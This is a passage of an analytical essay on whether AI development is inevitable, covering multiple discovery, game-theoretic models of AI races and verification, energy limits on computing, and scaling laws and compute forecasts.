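Mark Lemley, a patent lawyer at Stanford, avoided part of the selection problem in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) by starting from famous inventions. He found that nearly all of them had rival inventors. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell, who had not yet got his own to work. The US Supreme Court remarked that Morse and three Europeans had invented telegraphs so close together in time that none could have borrowed from the others. Edison contributed a better filament, made of bamboo, to a light bulb that others had already patented. Lemley argues that this happens because inventors have the same knowledge, work on the next small step and respond to the same changes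 in demand or in the price of materials.

In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed Lemley's facts about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt's steam engine, penicillin, and Henry Ford's dispute over the Selden car patent. The telegraph and the telephone, two of Lemley's clearest examples, are not among the cases they named. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), he complained of personal attacks and stood by his argument. But famous inventions are a biased sample too, because many people attempt something obviously worth having, and the lawsuits that follow record the losers' names.

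Written Description (2011), a patent-law blog, mentions penicillin and the photocopier as exceptions among famous inventions. Lemley thinks that true one-offs often come from accidents. That fits penicillin, but Chester Carlson developed the photocopier deliberately in the 1930s and then offered it to more than twenty companies that turned him down.

### What chance alone would produce

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed in 1979 that duplicate discoveries can be explained without assuming that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose many researchers independently attempt each possible discovery, each with a small chance of success. If *μ* is the average number who succeed, the probability that exactly *k* of them do is approximately *μᵏe*<sup>−*μ*</sup>/*k*!, the Poisson distribution. Simonton compared this formula, with *μ* at about 0.8, with data on 579 discoveries that had been made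 independently more than once.

| Independent discoverers | Recorded cases | Cases the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 435 |
| 3 | 104 | 116 |
| 4 | 18 | 23 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 1 |

The fit is close, and the formula also covers discoveries made by one person or by nobody, which no list of multiples includes. With *μ* at 0.8, it gives no discoverer for 45 per cent of the possible discoveries in the period, one for 36 per cent, and two or more for 19 per cent. So about two thirds of the discoveries actually made would have a single discoverer, which is far from Merton's picture. I would not put much weight on the exact shares, because they extrapolate to cases nobody can count, and other models might fit the recorded cases equally well.

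The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of researchers refusing to work on a discovery. The chance that somebody makes a given discovery is 1 − *e*<sup>−*μ*</sup>, or 55 per cent here. If one of a hundred equally able researchers refuses to work on it, the chance falls by less than half a percentage point. If half of them refuse, it falls to 33 per cent, and the rest need twice as long to reach 55 per cent. So duplicate discoveries may show that one person's refusal changes little, but they don't show the same for refusal by many, which would at least delay the discovery.

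Merton himself pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people it takes to solve one. He warned that if funders cut that number to avoid duplication, "the discovery may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He also thought that a scientific genius did the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, in which case some refusals would delay discovery much longer than others.

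This may matter in AI. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago, who runs an AI company, argues that very few people meaningfully advance the leading models. His example is a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta, which then reportedly offered five hundred million more. An offer that large is some evidence that the researcher would be hard to replace, though a company in a close race might pay as much to gain a few months.

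### Inventions that people did not use, or lost

Barnett and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from duplicate inventions, that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the prerequisites exist. They note that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart, and that British and German engineers separately ran jet engines in 1937. But duplicates show only that an invention was within reach when two people made it, and an invention that was equally within reach but that nobody made would leave no record.

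Drago replies with examples of techniques that people knew but did not use, or had and lost. His best example is the wheel in Mesoamerica, where craftsmen made small wheeled figures but nobody seems to have built carts. Historians often blame the lack of draught animals. Drago objects that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas. But llamas lived in the Andes, far from the people who made the figures. The handcart argument is stronger, although Europeans had used wagons for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages. It seems more likely that Mesoamericans overlooked a use for the wheel, or found it not worth the trouble, than that they decided against it. Either way, having the prerequisites for the cart did not lead them to build one. The figures also suggest that Mesoamericans discovered the wheel independently, which supports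 Barnett and colleagues.

The Greek geared device for predicting the positions of the Sun and Moon, from about the second century BC, is also a sound example. Simpler geared instruments survive from the centuries that followed, but nothing of similar complexity appeared until about the fourteenth century, even though the prerequisites had once been in place.

Drago's example of Roman concrete is weaker. He calls it the most resilient concrete ever made and says it was lost for nearly two millennia. It is durable, but modern concrete is stronger in many uses, and the English engineer John Smeaton was already using Italian volcanic ash, the key Roman ingredient, for a lighthouse in the 1750s. Drago's last example, the state, weakens his argument. He says that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states because they lacked the competition that produced them elsewhere,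 which is close to what believers in competitive pressure would predict.

Most of these techniques did spread eventually, so they are much stronger evidence against a fixed timetable than against Bostrom's conjecture, which gives no dates. Timing is also disputed in AI. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago answers that people had brought that moment forward by choices that did not maximise profit, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind modern language models and donors' backing of OpenAI as a non-profit. He thinks such choices saved decades. That is a guess, but the two-year gap does not show how long the wait would have been without them. Rival companies matched GPT-4 within about a year of its release, but they had read the same papers and seen OpenAI's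 results, so their models were not independent discoveries.

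## Why might one developer's restraint fail when rivals continue?

A developer that stops while its rivals continue loses some of what it already had, as the firm that stood still did in the two-firm example. So when any developer can gain by going further, all of them are under pressure to continue.

If developers stop work on a machine because they think it is dangerous, a rival may build it anyway, perhaps less carefully. The developers will then have given up their position without removing the danger.

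### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give a simple model of this problem. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Precautions lower a score by at most 1, so skimping on them decides many races when *μ* is small but few when it is large.

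Suppose two teams have *e* and *μ* both at 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its precautions to 0.9, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time and expects 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. Both stop at 0.5, because a team that then went down to 0.4 alone would expect 0.24 instead of 0.25. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each team expects half the payoff it would have expected if both had chosen total safety.

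Suppose one team goes back to total safety while its rival stays at 0.5. The careful team then wins only one race in eight. Its restraint lowers the chance of disaster only slightly, from 50 to 44 per cent, but halves the team's own prospects, from 0.25 to 0.125.

However, this assumes that the rival does not react. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the teams choose at the same time, but their payoffs also show what would happen if one team could first visibly commit to total safety. The rival's best choice would then be a safety level of about 0.82, because it can beat a slow opponent without taking so much risk. The chance of disaster would fall to 12 per cent, and the careful team's expected payoff would be 0.33, more than it got by racing. But the careful team could do better still by secretly cutting its precautions, so the rival needs some reason to believe the promise.

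The model gives these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Information also affects safety, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners. If every team knows its own and its rivals' capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it can't be very careful when the second team is close behind.

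Contrary to the usual rule, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats several others. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

These percentages depend on formulas that Armstrong and colleagues chose for simplicity, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that somebody always builds the AI, which means the teams cannot agree to leave it unbuilt. Its scale from 0 to 1 limits how much worse a team can rate a disaster than a rival's success.

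### Selection without anyone choosing it

The teams in the model calculate their chances, but in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how competition could push societies the same way even if nobody calculated anything. Suppose ten neighbouring states could build railways, and nine dislike what railways do to their towns. The tenth builds them and can move its army in two days instead of two weeks. Over the next century it absorbs some neighbours and others build railways to avoid the same fate, until railways are everywhere, though most of the states never wanted them.

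Dafoe calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Competition eliminates societies that decline a powerful technology or forces them to adopt it. This explains technological determinism without assuming that technology has a will of its own. The argument resembles Butler's, except that selection acts on people and their institutions as well as on machines.

Dafoe puts conditions on this mechanism, most prominently the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one laboratory for five years will see arguments, accidents and choices that could have gone otherwise, but someone who studies a continent over three centuries may see them cancel out. Dafoe thinks both observers can be right. Competition also has to be strong enough to punish societies that go without the technology, and the technology has to give its users military or economic power. The mechanism explains little about technologies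 that provide neither, or about a country that no rival can reach, such as Butler's Erewhon.

*Technological Change and the International System*, a study of why states adopt technology, argues that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, and that this pressure varies with the distribution of power among states. Selection among states is slow because it works through conquest, decline and imitation. It therefore gives little reason to expect that a state would suffer from delaying one technology by five years, unless that technology brought an advantage very quickly.

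### Two games that look alike

Whether restraint can last depends on what a developer would do if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it would continue, because continuing is best whatever the others do. The two-firm example was a prisoner's dilemma when the improvement cost 20. Here is another, for a state deciding whether to build a dangerous AI, with made-up numbers for what that state gets:

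| | The rival stops | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The state stops** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state continues** | 12 | 1 |

In an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma, the state would stop if it were sure that its rival would:

| | The rival stops | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The state stops** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state continues** | 2 | 1 |

The tables differ only in the value of continuing while the rival stops. In both, a state that expects its rival to continue will continue too, so an observer who sees a race can't tell which game the rivals are playing. But in the assurance game both could also stop, and neither would then want to start again.

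The second table comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), in which Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, is an assurance game. They start from their opponents' premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, other nuclear powers would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it was finished. They also think an advantage that large would require a sudden leap in capability, which would leave the least time to learn how to control the system. They add that whoever did control it could dominate their own country as easily as foreign ones, so an American victory might end American democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis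 over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

This is a good reply to people who want to race for military dominance, but it is much less useful against ordinary commercial competition because it applies only if superintelligence would be decisive. If AI improves gradually and spreads between countries, there may be no single prize too dangerous to win, and each small improvement may look more like the first table. Katzke and Futerman accept this limit. They say a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and they do not expect arms control for AI in general to succeed.

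Other economic models reach the opposite conclusion, sometimes because of what they leave out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) It defines each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a side that pauses alone always loses. The formula omits disasters that strike both sides. The paper justifies this by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate risk, while a loss of control lies in the future. Governments may think this way, but a reader who doubts that argument has no reason to accept the model's conclusion.

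*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a shared disaster and still predicts a race. It identifies a "suicide region" in which rivals deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) sets out payoffs of this kind. Suppose AGI is worth 100 and has an even chance of being safe, and each side loses 200 if it is not. The leader spends 10 to build it and takes 80 per cent of the value, and the follower takes the rest. The leader then expects 40 − 100 − 10 = −70, and the follower expects 10 − 100 = −90. Leading is better than following because the expected loss from disaster is the same for both and drops out of the comparison.

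If neither state deployed, though, both would get 0, and neither would want to give that up for −70 by deploying. With these numbers, the suicide region is an assurance game. The 2025 paper predicts that voluntary pauses will fail because they don't change the payoffs, but in an assurance game a pause only has to change what each side expects the other to do. If the loss from a disaster were 50 instead of 200, leading would be worth 5 and following −15. A state would then be tempted to deploy even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, making the game a prisoner's dilemma.

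Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate where one game turns into the other. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and catastrophe costs *C*. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about who would win a race, their formulas give these results:

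| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if the other pauses, races if the other races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser of a safe race still keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it complicates any agreement between unequal powers.

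Someone who thinks catastrophe means human extinction would probably put *C* far above 8.9, and should then stop even if rivals continue. Governments do not behave this way, which suggests that they think the risk is smaller than 15 per cent or do not think about it in these terms. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government action since 2023. Much of this evidence concerns the worries of researchers and the public. One of the stronger official acts they list is President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety tests, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

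*Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace's 2022 essay, had already criticised the assumption that a race is unavoidable. According to Matuschak's notes on the essay, she built her own model and found that the best strategy for avoiding catastrophe varied greatly with the inputs, often in unintuitive ways, and that for many reasonable inputs it was better not to race. This fits the tables above, where changing one entry changes the game. She also thought that people dismissed cooperation with China without looking into it. She had written to many machine-learning researchers in Asia and found it much like dealing with Americans, though such researchers do not decide what their governments do. Some of her examples of worldwide coordination are weaker. One is that almost nobody eats sand, but almost nobody would gain by eating it, so the example is not evidence that people will hold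 back from something that would benefit them.

### How people play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play an online race in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end won a prize. However, a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum.

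The researchers predicted that people would play Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their taste for risk, measured beforehand, would affect their choices. They found no significant evidence for either prediction. In their simplified version of the game, starting Safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium at 90 per cent, but players in that group still often chose Unsafe.

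The rival's last move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. When a player had just played Safe and was level in the race, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had just played Safe were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind, but this result was statistically significant only when Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for each player's first move.

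The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so we can't tell how much risk people would have taken without one. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the main worry about AI is that one developer's carelessness could ruin everyone. Still, if governments and companies match each other's moves as these players did, evidence that a rival has slowed down might do more to slow a race than a more frightening estimate of the risk.

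### What an agreement would have to show

That evidence would have to come from verification, ways for each party to check that the others are keeping an agreement. In the assurance game, verification does not have to be perfect. If a state thinks its rival will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 10*p* and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so stopping is better once *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. The threshold is this low because Katzke and Futerman make mutual restraint ten times as good as a mutual race. If it were only three times as good, *p* would have to exceed one half.

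In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone is not enough, since a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still cheat to get 12 instead of 10. Verification can change this if it catches cheating early. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of discovering a secret project in time for the other state to resume its own, leaving the cheat with 1 instead of 12. The expected payoff from cheating is then 12 − 11*q*, which is less than 10 if *q* exceeds 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Above that threshold, each state prefers to stop if its rival stops, which makes the game an assurance game. If inspectors find the project only after it has produced a decisive lead, the cheat still gets 12, so the incentive to cheat remains.

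So the parties to an agreement need to be able to confirm that nobody is running a forbidden project, and to do so before one could succeed, without revealing too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections open enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets as well. In the race model, learning about a rival's capability can also make a race more dangerous, although learning about its precautions can make the race safer, as it did with the team that bound itself to total safety. Ideally, inspectors would report whether a laboratory had kept the rules but not how close it was to a breakthrough.

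Katzke and Futerman think it is feasible to detect whether anyone is building superintelligence. A project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and states could keep their military computers elsewhere. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips could provide further checks. They concede that detection would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

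Defining a forbidden project is a harder problem. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, but companies use the largest data centres to build general-purpose systems for ordinary customers, and the next of these systems might be the one an agreement was meant to prevent. Governments can count buildings by satellite, but the images don't show whether a training run is permitted or what the other government believes. If one state thinks catastrophe is likely and the other thinks it is a remote possibility, the first is playing the assurance game and the second the prisoner's dilemma, so the first is right not to rely on trust.

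Their example shows how much a state's decision can depend on what it expects a rival to do. A state on the verge of building superintelligence thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and that a rival has a 20 per cent chance of building one if it doesn't. It regards losing control and falling under the rival's power as equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections could bring the chance of the rival building one below 10 per cent, the state would wait.

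Better monitoring is one way people might become able to make agreements that they cannot make now. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised this possibility in objecting to the Mechanize essay. He granted that humanity is not very coordinated, but argued that it may be becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. Step 3 of the argument assumes that nobody can bind all the rivals at once, which Kulveit thinks could be true today and false later. He did not claim that it would become false soon enough. In his view, people building tools for coordination are in a race with people trying to make human labour worthless.

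## Where do nature and cost set limits?

If rivals cannot agree to stop, natural limits or high costs may still stop them. Spending more cannot overcome a natural limit, but a cost limit may be temporary, since the next step may become cheaper or someone may find a use that justifies the price.

### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Before the erasure the memory may hold 0 or 1, and afterwards it holds 0 either way. Halving the number of possible states lowers the memory's entropy by *k*<sub>B</sub> ln 2, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so at temperature *T* the memory must release at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

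Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use Nvidia's H100 as an example, an AI chip often used as a unit of computing power. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is enough energy to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's bound.

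That comparison exaggerates the waste, because one operation switches many transistors. The paper's estimates imply between 480 and 48,000 switches for a 16-bit operation on a well-designed chip. If each switch erases one bit, the H100 uses between 5,000 and 500,000 times the minimum. The H100 dates from 2022, but newer chips would not change that range much. The research institute Epoch AI found that efficiency improved by about 28 per cent a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a chip four years newer would be less than three times as efficient.

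Engineers could not close the whole gap with this kind of chip, because random heat would flip bits stored with so little energy. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* per switch, some 140 times Landauer's bound. Neural networks tolerate errors, so they might work below that minimum. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, probably more than they use for switching. Allowing for both, Ho and colleagues estimate that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. At the recent rate of improvement, chips would reach that level in the mid-2040s.

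That estimate covers only conventional chips. Landauer's bound applies to erasing information. A reversible computer avoids erasing it and could in principle use less energy, though nobody has built a practical one for this kind of work. The bound also sets a minimum energy per erased bit, which doesn't by itself limit intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human intelligence is evidently physically possible on a small fraction of the power one H100 uses.

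Energy limits how much computing people can do on Earth. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines the estimate of maximum chip efficiency with 1 per cent of the energy the Earth gives off each year to get a ceiling of about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. With today's energy consumption and less efficient chips, the ceiling would be 8 × 10³⁴. The largest publicly known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's count. The higher ceiling is about 400 billion times that. But the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a single training run would reach the lower ceiling in 12 years and the higher one in 17.

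Cost would end such growth sooner. Chips of a given performance have become about 30 per cent cheaper each year, so a fivefold annual increase in computing raises the cost about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to more than the world's annual output in a little over nine years.

### Rescher's rising price of discovery

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science will never reach a final discovery, but each advance costs more than the last. Scientists find new phenomena largely by observing nature under conditions nobody has reached before, such as higher energies or lower temperatures. Once they have found most of what their instruments can reveal, they need more powerful ones. Those instruments also lead to questions nobody could have asked before, so the questions don't run out. The giant accelerator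 that physicists wanted and Congress cancelled in 1993 fits his account.

Rescher proposed that the number of first-rate findings grows with the logarithm of all the effort scientists have put in. Suppose a field puts in the same effort every year and makes 100 such findings between its tenth year and its hundredth. The next 100 will take until its thousandth year. To keep making discoveries at a steady rate, the field would have to increase its cumulative effort by the same percentage every year. Rescher expected science to slow down, but not end, once its budgets stopped growing. His rule is hard to test because it depends on which findings people count as first-rate.

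Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, avoided that problem by studying things that already have a measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip. They treated growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so expensive equipment counts as extra people. As the blog Nintil explains, they were asking what progress had cost, not disputing that it had continued.

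Chip density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by 6.8 per cent a year, as The Register reported in *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). The chip industry had to double its research effort every ten years to keep the same pace.

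The economists found a similar pattern in farming and medicine. American crop yields rose fairly steadily, while research on corn and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold in 40 years on the narrowest measure. In medicine, research effort grew about ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, but the number of new drugs approved each year less than doubled. Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and also found a decline in research productivity.

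Whether chip researchers have become less productive depends on how progress is measured. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while one in the 2010s added billions. Measured by transistors added, researchers became vastly more productive. Their productivity fell only if progress means growth by a constant percentage, which is the right measure when users need each improvement to be a multiple of the last.

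Bloom and colleagues say that growth continued because increases in research effort offset the fall in productivity. Chip companies kept paying because each doubling was still worth more than it cost, and because they treated the doublings as a shared plan. Rising costs are therefore not yet a limit. But research effort cannot outgrow the economy forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher, so there is no assurance that progress will continue.

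### How much computing does an improvement take?

AI developers have an unusually exact version of Rescher's rule. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how badly language models predicted the next token of a text, and found that this error fell roughly as

error = *a* × *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

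where *C* is the computing power used in training and *a* is a constant. Doubling *C* lowers the error by only 3.4 per cent. To halve it, a developer has to raise *C* by a factor *x* for which *x*<sup>−0.05</sup> = ½. That makes *x* = 2²⁰, or about a million.

A factor of a million looks prohibitive, but at the fivefold annual growth seen since 2020, developers would get there in less than nine years. It also turned out that they could do better than the formula. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that earlier models had been too large for the amount of text their developers trained them on. They fitted a law with separate terms for model size *N* and number of training tokens *D*:

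error = 1.69 + 406/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 411/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

If a developer balances size and data well, the sum of the last two terms falls roughly as *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>, so halving it takes about 90 times the computing power. The constant 1.69 does not fall, because it represents the unpredictability of text. Nobody can be sure of the next word in a novel, for example. The formula puts the error of the paper's own model, Chinchilla, at about 1.94, so no amount of computing power could have halved it. This would be a limit of nature, but only on predicting text.

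For performance on tasks rather than text prediction, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. They took from Epoch AI's data a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training computing, the same logarithmic pattern that Rescher described. Since index points have no natural value, the formula cannot show whether the next 15 are worth ten times the computing.

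Developers have also found ways to get the same results with less computing. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of about 700. Estimates of the recent saving range from threefold a year for basic training on text to tenfold a year for the whole process, which now includes reinforcement learning and lengthy reasoning before the model answers. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens what succeeds. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most scaling laws for reinforcement learning are unpublished, so outsiders cannot estimate the cost of the next improvement as they could in 2020.

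These savings appear to depend on spending. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that better methods saved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If developers stopped buying more computing power, better methods might also help them less.

### Can training keep growing until 2030?

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. It estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow, including the delay caused by having to finish each training step before starting the next. It did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run. Late 2026 is early to judge the forecast, but some figures are already available.

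| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030, in operations | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹, using 1 to 5 gigawatts | The largest known site has about 1.1 gigawatts |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰, using 2 to 45 gigawatts | All AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts in January |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, using the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | The world had the equivalent of over 15 million in January |
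| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Developers do not publish what they have left |
| Delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | The largest known run is 6,000 times below the lower figure |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 6 gigawatts. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts. To reach 6 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the record would have to double about every 20 months. That seems feasible, since Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. More efficient chips account for part of that growth, however.

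Construction time may matter more than the total supply of electricity. Epoch AI argues that growth should slow because larger sites take longer to build. The company xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, but very large data centres usually take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion was due to take four or five. Companies therefore have to commit to the largest sites years before they need them.

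The supply of chips has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports the world total for January. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of another 2 million H100s in chips designed by Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world total grew as fast, it would pass a billion H100 equivalents by the end of 2030, more than ten times Epoch AI's figure of 100 million for one training run.

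However, sales grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so 2.5-fold is already a slowdown. It is also slower than the growth in the size of training runs. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and chip supply 2.5-fold, that run's share of the world's computing power grows more than sixfold in four years. Developers can make up some of the difference by training for longer or using less precise arithmetic, but not indefinitely.

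Data is the hardest constraint to check. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, expects natural text to run out around the end of the decade and warns that training on reasoning may mostly draw out abilities a model already has. If so, progress could take decades longer, since the computing used for training is also expected to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Epoch AI included images, video and repeated use of the same text in its estimate, and speculated that text written by AI could add substantially more. Neither source could measure how useful these substitutes would be.

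Training runs may have fallen behind the forecast. If Grok 4's is still the largest, training compute must grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. But developers now seldom disclose these figures, so a larger run may already have taken place. Nothing public in 2026 rules out the forecast, but there is little room for delay.

### Cheaper models and a dearer frontier

A given AI ability can still become cheap even if the largest training runs are constrained. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of AI models from April 2024 to November 2025 and the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. It used the models that were the best value at release to estimate how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed over time.

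| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The programming estimate rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. Some earlier studies found much faster declines, partly because they measured the price per token, and newer models use more tokens per question. To separate technical progress from price competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which many companies can sell, and adjusted for cheaper chips. They attributed the remaining fall in price, about threefold each year, to better methods.

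Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose threefold to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, setting a record costs ten times as much as before. On the science questions, about half of the progress among the best-value models disappeared once the researchers held spending constant. Spending mattered much less in programming and mathematics.

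An ability that is too expensive this year may be affordable to a developer who waits two years, so cost is unlikely to stop capability at any particular level. It is more likely to slow the leading developer, because the leader has to pay before prices fall and the research that lowers prices may be getting harder.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending grows about fourfold a year. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, the companies as a group would have to use savings or outside money to keep building at this rate.

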